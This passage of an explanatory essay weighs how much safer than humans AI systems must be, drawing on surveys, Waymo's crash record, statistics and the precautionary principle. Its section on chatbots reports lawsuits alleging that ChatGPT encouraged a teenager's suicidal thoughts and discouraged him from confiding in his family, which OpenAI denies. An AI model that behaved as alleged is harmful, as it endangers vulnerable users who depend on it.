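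Each participant judged only one kind of vehicle, so nobody knowingly set a stricter standard for machines. Most of them did not accept the existing death rate from human drivers either. A driverless car five times as safe as South Korean drivers would impose 17 micromorts a year, still nearly eight times the risk that half of the South Korean participants said they would accept. The multiple compares the risks people would like each kind of vehicle to pose, which are far below the risk they live with. Liu and colleagues also warned that many people struggle with very small numbers.

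As a check, they asked South Korean students to imagine taking a taxi. Some students imagined a human driver of average safety, and others imagined an equally safe driverless taxi. On a ten-point scale, they rated the acceptability of the risk at 4.57 with the human driver and 4.01 with the machine. A further 120 students, who read that the driverless taxi was five times as safe, rated it 4.61. That is consistent with a multiple of five, but a taxi twice as safe might have scored just as high, and the researchers did not test one.

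The students feared the driverless taxi more and trusted it less. Their lower trust statistically explained why they were less willing to accept the risk, while their greater fear did not. A survey of 292 Chinese students found the same. Fear was more closely related to the South Koreans' willingness to get in. If distrust means doubting that the machine is as safe as the researchers said, part of the demand is a disagreement about facts, which a good safety record could reduce.

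### Better than the average driver

American surveys suggest that the demand may also come from people's high opinion of their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tried to separate this from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer program even when it does at least as well as a person. *How safe is safe enough?* reports their three studies, with 4,566 people in total.

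In the first study, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a driverless car and half about a human driver for Uber or Lyft. Only 11 percent would ride in a driverless car that avoided 10 percent of the average driver's accidents. Participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove the way the participants themselves did, and the median answer was 66 percent.

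That answer is more plausible than it looks. If 20 drivers out of 100 cause 80 percent of the accidents, the other 80 each cause a quarter of the average number. Any of those 80 could truthfully say that 75 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The scale also gave people no way to rate themselves below average, so in the second study Shariff and colleagues asked 896 people to rank themselves against other American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of them, but half of all drivers cannot be in the safest quarter.

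In both studies, people who rated themselves more highly demanded more of driverless cars, and of human drivers too. In the third study, with 1,925 people, the average participant wanted a hired driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a driverless car to be safer than 79 percent. That is 18 percentage points above the median driver for the human and 29 for the machine. People therefore wanted about three fifths as much extra safety from a hired driver as from a driverless car.

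The third study was mainly an attempt to correct participants' self-ratings. Half the participants first read that most people overestimate their abilities, including their driving. They then ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other participants. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands of driverless cars did not measurably change. If people wanted very safe driverless cars because they thought themselves excellent drivers, lowering their self-ratings should have made them demand less safety from the cars.

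Even an accurate rating of one's own driving only helps decide whether to ride in the cars oneself, not whether they may replace other, much worse drivers. People seem slow to compare the machines with those drivers. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, found that Americans who worried more about dangerous driving in their area were, overall, hardly any more likely to rate AI as the better driver. Worry was directly associated with slightly more favourable ratings of AI drivers, but also with less enthusiasm for AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

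All of these answers are about cars that most participants had never been in. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after setting off, so actual behaviour could differ a lot.

### The accuracy people want from medical AI

People want medical software to meet a stricter standard than nurses do, even though they can't defend this by claiming to be better than the average nurse themselves. In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, chosen at random. One question described a nurse who assesses patients with chest pain and correctly refers 84 of every 100 real emergencies. The physicians wanted an AI system to catch 95, and the general public wanted it to catch all 100.

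The nurse would also refer 66 of every 100 patients who did not need it, and both groups wanted the AI to cut that to 50. The public's standard was very demanding, because the only certain way to miss nobody is to refer everybody. The physicians' standard is more realistic but could still do harm. If a clinic rejected a system that caught 90 of every 100 emergencies because it fell short of 95, it would keep a nurse who catches 84, and six more of every 100 emergency patients would go home with a condition that might kill them.

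Only 45 percent of the physicians and 31 percent of the public replied, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. But other medical staff have given similar answers. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3 percent said an AI system's error rate must match that of the best dermatologist, whom few patients see.

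In Copenhagen, a hospital's new software for reading knee X-rays misread its first patient's X-ray, and the team was surprised at how sceptical this made them. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, then polled 44 colleagues in the radiology department. On average, the respondents would accept errors in 11.3 percent of readings by people and 6.8 percent by AI. Unlike Liu's participants, they answered both questions, so they could see that they were setting two standards. Earlier research had found error rates of 10 to 14 percent for people and 13 percent for this software, so neither would have met the standard for AI. The poll was informal and very small, but it shows how a department could reject software that makes about as many mistakes as its own staff.

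### Who gets the blame

People may make these demands because they find a machine's mistake harder to forgive. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people blamed a driverless car more than a human driver for identical harm. GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, did too, although Chu and colleagues thought it might do so for different reasons. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference among 2,647 people who learned that an accident had happened but not how.

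Other experiments found no difference. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people cases from driving, medicine and war in which a person and a machine, acting independently, both contributed to some harm. Participants blamed whichever had broken the rules, and blamed machines no more than people for breaking them. Perhaps people who know little about an accident assume that the machine was defective, and stop assuming it once they learn who broke the rules. That cannot explain everything, because Chu's participants judged the machine more harshly even when it did exactly what the human driver did.

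People sometimes blame a machine less than a person. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes an experiment in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When both made mistakes, participants put more of the blame on the person. The institute suggested that people do not yet see such a car as able to decide freely. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an experiment in which people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a corporation for choosing a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. People do not always judge a machine's fault to be worse, and a safety standard should not rest on the assumption that they do.

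A machine cannot pay damages, so it also matters whom people blame instead. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Thirty-six percent of them gave some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the person using it, and not just to the company that had supplied it. The range depends on how the researchers measured this shift.

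None of the cases was a road crash, where people may be more inclined to blame those behind the machine. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites an experiment in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash if the car was driving itself. But anger at a machine does little to protect its victims if they receive less compensation.

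### Harm from a safety device

People are especially harsh on things that were supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. In another experiment, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself.

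Among 10,000 people, the first vaccine leaves 200 unprotected, while the second leaves 100 unprotected and itself harms one. Assuming the harms are equally serious, choosing the first vaccine means 99 more people are harmed if everyone is exposed to the disease. If only one in a thousand is exposed, the first vaccine is the better choice. A person who refuses the second vaccine without asking how common the disease is has not weighed the danger.

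The smoke alarm verdict is easier to defend. The alarm's maker sold protection, and buyers may have relied on it and taken fewer precautions of their own. If the company was careless, larger damages could be a fair penalty for breaking that trust. But damages come after a fire, and a buyer choosing an alarm still has to ask which one makes her house less likely to burn down.

Companies that promise very safe cars invite the same reaction. Supporters of driverless cars have often said that they would prevent 90 to 94 percent of road deaths. Shariff and colleagues traced the 94 percent to an estimate of how many crashes involve human error. The prediction assumes that driverless cars would prevent all of those crashes and cause none of their own. The researchers suggested that the industry should talk less about safety, because each death looks worse beside such a promise. A more honest remedy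 would be for companies to promise less and publish the number of deaths they expect.

### When the cause matters

Wolff's *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* offers a better defence of treating deaths differently. Wolff argued that multiplying the size of a hazard by its probability leaves out its cause, which people also care about. A house fire might start because a rodent gnawed through a wire, an electrician was negligent or someone committed arson. The deaths are equally gruesome, but a society might want to stop the arsonists first, even if better wiring would save more lives for the same money.

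Fear, blame and shame are responses to the hazard, its probability or its cause. Wolff compared two train derailments to show how blame can depend on the cause alone. Faulty track maintenance causes the first. The second happens when a car bursts a tyre, skids through a fence and ends up in front of the train. Even if the two are equally likely and kill the same number of people, people will blame the railway far more for the first.

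Wolff distinguished several kinds of bad conduct, including recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows that an action is dangerous and does not take this properly into account, while a negligent person fails to think about the danger at all. Drunk drivers are often reckless. A company is reckless if it knows that its cars miss pedestrians at dusk and runs them anyway, but it may have done nothing wrong if it tested them thoroughly and one then had a freak accident. So if the cause of a death matters because of blame, a death caused by a drunk driver can deserve *more* attention than one caused by a machine. The cause may be a reason to treat a death differently, but knowing only that a machine caused it is not enough to decide.

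As Wolff described it, people feel shame when they identify with whoever let the harm happen. After a train crash, citizens may be ashamed that their country still relies on a driver noticing a light. Organisations have a similar motive to avoid deaths in their own area of responsibility. An official who licenses driverless cars may have to answer for every person the cars kill, whereas nobody resigns over the people human drivers kill in the same week. Refusing the licence protects the official's reputation. Wolff pointed out that this is rational if reputation is the goal, but he took no view on whether policy should have that goal. It is hard to justify exposing cyclists to a greater risk of death to spare an official embarrassment.

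### Deliberate designs and repeated faults

A company designs its cars over years, with test data and lawyers, and profits from them, whereas a tired driver makes a mistake in a second. This seems to justify expecting more of the company, and jurors may agree. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. Hans found no support for the explanation that jurors do this because corporations have more money.

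Much of this higher standard is compatible with counting every death the same. Fitting a second sensor, at $200 a car, to 100,000 cars would cost $20 million. If that prevented two deaths, it would cost $10 million for each death prevented, less than the $14.2 million that the U.S. Department of Transportation would spend to prevent any death. A company that leaves the sensor out to save money has behaved badly by the ordinary standard. Unlike a driver in traffic, it also had the time and the figures to work this out. A drunk driver who saves the price of a taxi also gains by endangering others, so profit alone adds less to the company's blame than it seems to.

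Faults that repeat across a fleet are a stronger reason for caution. When one driver falls asleep at the wheel, we learn little about other drivers. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian it failed to detect, every car with the same software may have the same fault, so it makes sense to investigate that death more urgently than one from an ordinary crash. Lenskjold and colleagues noted that medical software is usually "locked", so it gives the same answer for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one, including when that answer is wrong.

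Many driverless cars can get stuck at once if they depend on the same remote staff, a risk human drivers don't share. Slotkin (2026) gives an example in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco, driverless Waymo cars treated the junctions as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before they went on. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars blocked the junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions.

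Engineers can also repair a shared software fault by updating every car, whereas there is no comparable way to correct every careless driver. How dangerous the fault is therefore depends on how soon the company notices it and whether it can stop the fleet until the repair is ready. A regulator can check both without requiring the cars to be five times as safe as human drivers.

### The charge of a double standard

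Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, told the San Francisco story to make the opposite point. The stalled cars made the news, while about 115 Americans died in crashes with human drivers on an average day. (NHTSA's estimate for 2025 is equivalent to about 100 a day.) Slotkin calls this a double standard that "allows people to die" because it slows the adoption of safer cars, and blames it on drivers who compare the machines with an idealised version of themselves. Defant (2026) also argues in *Driverless Cars and Human Error* that driverless cars only have to be safer than human drivers, not perfect.

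Slotkin's diagnosis is probably incomplete. Shariff's participants still demanded as much safety from driverless cars after they had lowered their opinion of their own driving. People don't simply accept the risk from human drivers either, since half of Liu's South Korean participants would have accepted only about an eighth of the risk they faced. A driver who wants both driverless and human-driven cars to be much safer may be holding them to the same standard, which human drivers also fail to meet.

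But people can't refuse both the risk from human drivers and the risk from machines. If the human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, a rule that machines must be five times as safe keeps out any machine that would kill more than 20. If the regulator rejects one that would kill 25, the human drivers stay and 75 more people die each year. Someone who was sure of those figures could defend the decision only by counting each death caused by the machine as worse than four deaths caused by people. In the British survey of rail and road deaths, respondents added far less weight than that when a business was to blame instead of another person.

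Even if every death counts the same, doubt about the figures can justify a wide margin of safety. Liu's results suggest that distrust of the figures explains much of what people ask for. Slotkin's argument is therefore strongest where the machines already have a long record on the same roads.

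## When there is no death rate to compare

Even Waymo, the American robotaxi company with the longest public record, has not driven enough miles to establish how often its cars kill people. Many other uses of AI have no measured death rate. Without a death rate, people have to judge a technology partly by its first few deaths and decide how cautious to be about a risk whose size nobody knows.

### Learning from one death

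Suppose a regulator expects a new driverless car to kill one person per 100 million miles, which is close to the human rate. She is far from certain, so she gives her guess only as much weight as a real record of 100 million miles with one death in it. As the cars drive, she adds their record to this imaginary one:

estimated rate = (1 + deaths observed) ÷ (100 million miles + miles driven)

She can revise her estimate as evidence comes in by Bayesian updating, the standard method in probability theory. If the cars drive another 100 million miles and kill nobody, her estimate falls to 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. If they kill one person, it stays at 1.0, twice as high as it would have been without that death. On American roads, where 36,640 people died in 2025, one more death raises the estimated rate by about 0.003 percent.

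The difference could easily change her decision. On the same assumptions, she starts with a 33 percent probability that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who kill 1.10 people per 100 million miles. That probability falls to 11 percent if nobody dies and rises to 35 percent if one person does. She might let the company expand the fleet if nobody dies, but keep it at its present size if one person does.

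She can do all this without thinking that the victim's death is worse than any other. She may learn just as much from an accident that kills nobody. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked, but then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The woman survived, so a regulator who looked only at deaths would have missed a serious fault.

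Early deaths also lose their special importance as the record grows. After 10 billion miles and 100 deaths, one more death would raise the regulator's estimate by only 1 percent. Anyone who gives early robotaxi deaths extra weight because they are informative should therefore expect to give later ones less. Extra weight based on dread, by contrast, could last as long as the dread did.

How much one death should change the estimate also depends on how sure people were beforehand. If the regulator had trusted her first guess as much as data from a billion miles of driving, her two possible estimates would have been 0.91 and 1.0. An engineer who has watched years of successful tests and a cyclist who has seen none can reasonably react differently to the same crash.

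Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that the public treats some accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains, whereas a small accident at a nuclear plant may alarm a whole country if people see it as a sign of something worse. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. He suggested that preventing such accidents might be worth more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies.

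But people can also read too much into an accident. A death is evidence against a machine only to the extent that a safe machine would have been less likely to cause it. If a speeding driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash is almost no evidence about the robotaxi's software, even if many newspapers report it.

### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were safer than human drivers. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving that mile without one is 1 − *F*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ.

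Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *F* was 0.0000000109. They looked for a distance so long that cars as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

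This is what statisticians mean by 95 percent confidence. It does not mean that the cars are 95 percent likely to be safer than people, because that probability also depends on what one believed beforehand. The 95 percent level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock noted that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent for components, which would cut the required distance to 64 million miles, while 99 percent would raise it to 422 million.

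A real fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock also gave a formula for records that include failures, which shows how much each death adds to the distance required.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. If the rate is near that of human drivers, researchers would need to count about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20 percent, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The same fleet of 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that the task gets harder as cars get safer, because there are fewer deaths to count.

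Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to compare injury rates. That is why most of what we know about robotaxis concerns injuries.

### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares these cars with human drivers on similar streets in the same five areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers four cities from 2021 to 2024.

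| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo's analysis) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's analysis) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The two analyses cover different kinds of crash, so the 68 percent does not contradict the 82 percent. When the institute counted only crashes with injuries, it found 81 percent fewer (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

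By August 2026, Waymo cars had also been in three fatal crashes, which Reyes (2026) lists in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver crashed into an empty Waymo in standstill traffic. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park, and another vehicle then struck the rider. In the August 2026 crash in Dallas, police said a human driver hit a man crossing the road and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, as FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reported. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* describes the Waymo as not at fault in any of the three.

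The first two crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. At the national average for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance. But cars as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths about 43 percent of the time, so the lower count is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. The national average also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo had hardly driven. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it has too few miles for one.

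The figure for human drivers includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own, so leaving out the fatal crashes because other people caused them would be fair only if those drivers were left out too.

Kalra and Paddock's target of 275 million miles is for a fleet with no deaths. With three deaths, Waymo needs 711 million miles, and its total so far is 271.3 million. Its cars covered about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so at that pace they would need more than two further years without a death.

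One could instead use injuries to estimate deaths. If fatal crashes had fallen by 95 percent, as serious ones did, Waymo's cars would be in a fatal crash roughly once every 1.8 billion miles. They have already been in two over a much shorter distance. That may be bad luck, but another possible explanation is that a robotaxi never drives drunk but can do much less about a drunk driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often.

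### Objections to the comparison

The human drivers in these comparisons include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the results may not show how the cars compare with an attentive, sober driver. Waymo says it cannot easily make that comparison, because nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. But a government deciding whether robotaxis should replace some existing traffic needs a comparison with existing drivers, including drunk ones.

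Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, said that 45 percent of the reported crashes involved cars without passengers, according to The Verge Today. This probably lowers the injury rate, since an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated.

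The institute's result depends on judgement as well. Companies must report even trivial bumps by driverless cars, so Teoh and colleagues read 736 crash reports and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 22 percent as definite or possible cases. Another team might have counted more, but the difference would disappear only if it counted more than three times as many Waymo crashes. The institute also relied on Waymo for the number of miles driven. In Austin, it found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though the cars had driven little there.

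A more troubling omission is crashes that a robotaxi helps cause without touching anyone. In October 2025, a Waymo took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV steered around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something hits its car, so this one would not count. The same rule applies to human drivers, but stopping in dangerous places is one of the more common faults that Understanding AI found when it reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes. Most of the other crashes were clearly the fault of human drivers.

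These objections may well shrink Waymo's advantage, but they seem very unlikely to remove it, because human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes. They matter more to the question of deaths. In January 2026, the transport writer David Zipper published *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. His claim is still true of deaths, but it is no longer a reasonable description of injuries on city streets.

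### The freeway restrictions

A good safety record on city streets is also weak evidence of safety on other roads. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Several had driven into a construction closure. Waymo said that nobody had crashed or been hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The cars kept running on city streets.

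Waymo already knew about the problem. It had paused freeway rides in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could enter closed freeway lanes at speed. Six incidents on two days in April helped prompt the recall, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, had argued in July that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by a single incident or viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is good advice for estimating a crash rate, but it would not have helped California much. The regulator had learned that the same kind of mistake was still happening months after a recall, on roads where Waymo had driven too few miles to calculate a crash rate. Waiting for someone to die would have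 added little to what the regulator already knew. The order was also narrow, and did not affect the streets where the evidence was good.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Waymo's record has gaps, but it includes counts of crashes and miles, and a human crash rate to compare them with. Chatbots have none of these, and the public mostly has a series of lawsuits to go on.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November, four of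 them about suicides. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, but a settlement does not establish what caused a death.

OpenAI's figures describe conversations, not deaths, and don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also reported that a new model responded as the company wanted in 91 percent of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent.

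About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many would probably have talked to it about how they felt. An investigator could not conclude from those conversations that the chatbot had caused the deaths, because people who are already suicidal have a reason to bring up the subject.

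For the same reason, a real effect could be very hard to see. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1 percent, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, far more than the lawsuits describe. If it lowered the rate by 1 percent, it would prevent as many, but prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits. The lawsuits cannot show which is closer to the truth, because they include only cases in which a family found the conversations, blamed the company and was able to sue.

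There is some evidence that chatbots help. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3 percent said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. But the survey had no comparison group and could not reach anyone who had died. It shows that some people believe a chatbot saved them, but we can't subtract their number from the number of deaths in the lawsuits.

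Researchers could in principle do much better. A company could give a new safety feature to some users before others and compare how many in each group died. To detect a 10 percent difference in suicides over a year, it would need about 17 million people in each group. The largest companies have enough users, but they would need access to death records and a defensible way of getting consent. From July 2027, a California law will require companies that run companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services. Those figures will be useful, though they won't measure deaths.

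Until such studies exist, a single death is more useful for finding faults than for estimating a rate. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The company could start fixing that weakness without knowing whether ChatGPT had caused more deaths than it had prevented.

### Known and unknown odds

Economists and philosophers call uncertainty about probabilities "ambiguity". In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a bet that shows how strongly people dislike it. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. You can win $100 by betting on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

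| Choice | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red (30 balls) | Black (between 0 and 60 balls) |
| B | Red or yellow (between 30 and 90 balls) | Black or yellow (60 balls) |

Many people bet on red in A and on black or yellow in B, choosing the bet with known odds each time. But no single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Preferring red to black in A implies that red is more likely than black. Yellow wins with either bet in B, so preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that black is more likely than red.

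Many of the people who made these choices, including some experts in decision theory, stood by them after Ellsberg explained the contradiction. He therefore disagreed with readers who thought these people were simply confused.

The economist Howard Raiffa replied that in choice A, a person can toss a coin and bet on black if it lands heads or yellow if it lands tails. Their chance of winning is then exactly 1 in 3 whatever the mixture, the same as with red, so they have no reason to pay extra to avoid the unknown colours. This does not work for machines, because a region that licenses a driverless car with an unknown death rate cannot toss a coin to bet against that rate.

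Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in that region. The car's makers expect it to kill 80, but any number from 20 to 200 is plausible. A regulator who goes by the best estimate will allow the car and expect to save 20 people a year. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule that fits Ellsberg's choices, which is to judge each option by the worst of the probabilities one takes seriously. A regulator who follows this rule will treat the car as if it killed 200 people a year and refuse to allow it.

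The second approach is appealing for good reasons. Any error in the estimate applies to every car in the fleet, so the errors will not cancel out. The makers may also know more than they have published, just as the person who filled Ellsberg's urn may know more than the gambler. And the estimate is likely to be too low if companies apply for licences only when their own tests look good, because among ten equally dangerous cars, the one with the best test results will usually have been lucky.

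But the last two reasons do not require a separate rule for unknown odds. A regulator who suspects that companies hide bad results, or that the companies that apply tend to be those with lucky test results, should raise her best estimate from 80 to perhaps 95 or 110. If she then also judges the car by its worst case, she counts the same doubt twice. The worst-case rule also depends heavily on which probabilities she takes seriously. Someone can nearly always describe a slightly worse possibility, and the rule gives her no way to decide which ones to leave out.

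Defenders of best estimates also argue that not knowing is often a reason to try something on a small scale. Suppose a second car is equally likely to kill 40 people a year or 180. Its expected toll is 110, so a regulator who had to decide once and for all should reject it. But she could allow it in a tenth of the region for a year, which would cause one extra death on average. By the end of the year the cars would have killed about four people or about 18, and she would probably know which kind of car it was. She could then ban it if it was the bad kind. If it was the good kind, she could license it and save 60 people a year. Because the car has an even chance of being the good kind, the trial would save about 30 lives on average in each later year.

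People who dislike ambiguity can accept this argument, since a trial turns unknown odds into known ones. They can fairly add that people in the trial area bear the danger for everyone else, and that if the car is the bad one, eight more of them will die than would with human drivers. The argument also assumes that the regulator can measure the result and withdraw the machine. She can do both with a fleet of cars, but a trial would do little to settle the disputed probability of an AI catastrophe, which could not be undone.

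The main difficulty with chatbots is measuring how many deaths they cause. Hundreds of millions of people already use them, but nobody compares users' deaths with those of similar non-users. Their use is therefore like a trial that collects almost no useful data, because people are exposed to the risk while we learn very little about its size.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known argument for caution under uncertainty is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. A stronger version, the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, calls for precautions even when scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and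 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that the mild version of the precautionary principle is sensible but close to a truism, since nobody seriously thinks governments should wait for certainty. His main objection to the strong version was that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. It would forbid driverless cars because they might kill people, and it would also forbid banning them because people might then be killed by human drivers. Sunstein thought the principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They tend to notice the risks of new things and overlook those of familiar ones.

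A defender could make the principle consistent by treating harm from action as worse than harm from inaction. But the principle would then depend on the distinction between killing and failing to save, which gives a government that already licenses human drivers little reason to reject a machine that drives more safely.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only under three conditions taken from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. These conditions answer Sunstein's objection because they keep the principle from applying in most cases.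 It does not apply to robotaxis on city streets, because injury rates there are known and robotaxis could save lives, a gain that nobody should treat as unimportant.

Daniel Steel's reply, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), is more useful for everyday regulation. He argued that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it is meant to prevent. If a merely possible harm is enough to ban a robotaxi, a merely possible harm from the ban is enough to rule out the ban. The regulator therefore has to require stronger evidence of harm, such as a known fault or a pattern of crashes, until the principle allows at least one option. Steel also held that when several precautions would work, the regulator should choose the one with the fewest bad side effects.

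California's freeway order does fairly well by this standard. The evidence of danger was a fault that had recurred after a recall, and the argument that more people would die without driverless freeway rides was speculative. A ban on the whole fleet would have done worse, because there is good evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries on city streets.

Chatbots are harder to judge because there is little evidence of how many deaths they cause or prevent. A rule that made them end any conversation about suicide might protect some users but cut off others who have nobody else to talk to at the time, and no one knows which group is larger. Precautions that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary are easier to defend. A company could test its safeguards in conversations that last for hours, make it easy to reach a crisis line, and give independent researchers the data to find out whether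 its users are more or less likely to die.

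## Stricter entry tests for new hazards, and what they cost

Steel wanted a ban to meet the same test as the product it prohibits. American law has instead mostly used one procedure for hazards people already live with and a harsher one for new ones. Huber (1983) argued in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that this difference makes life more dangerous.

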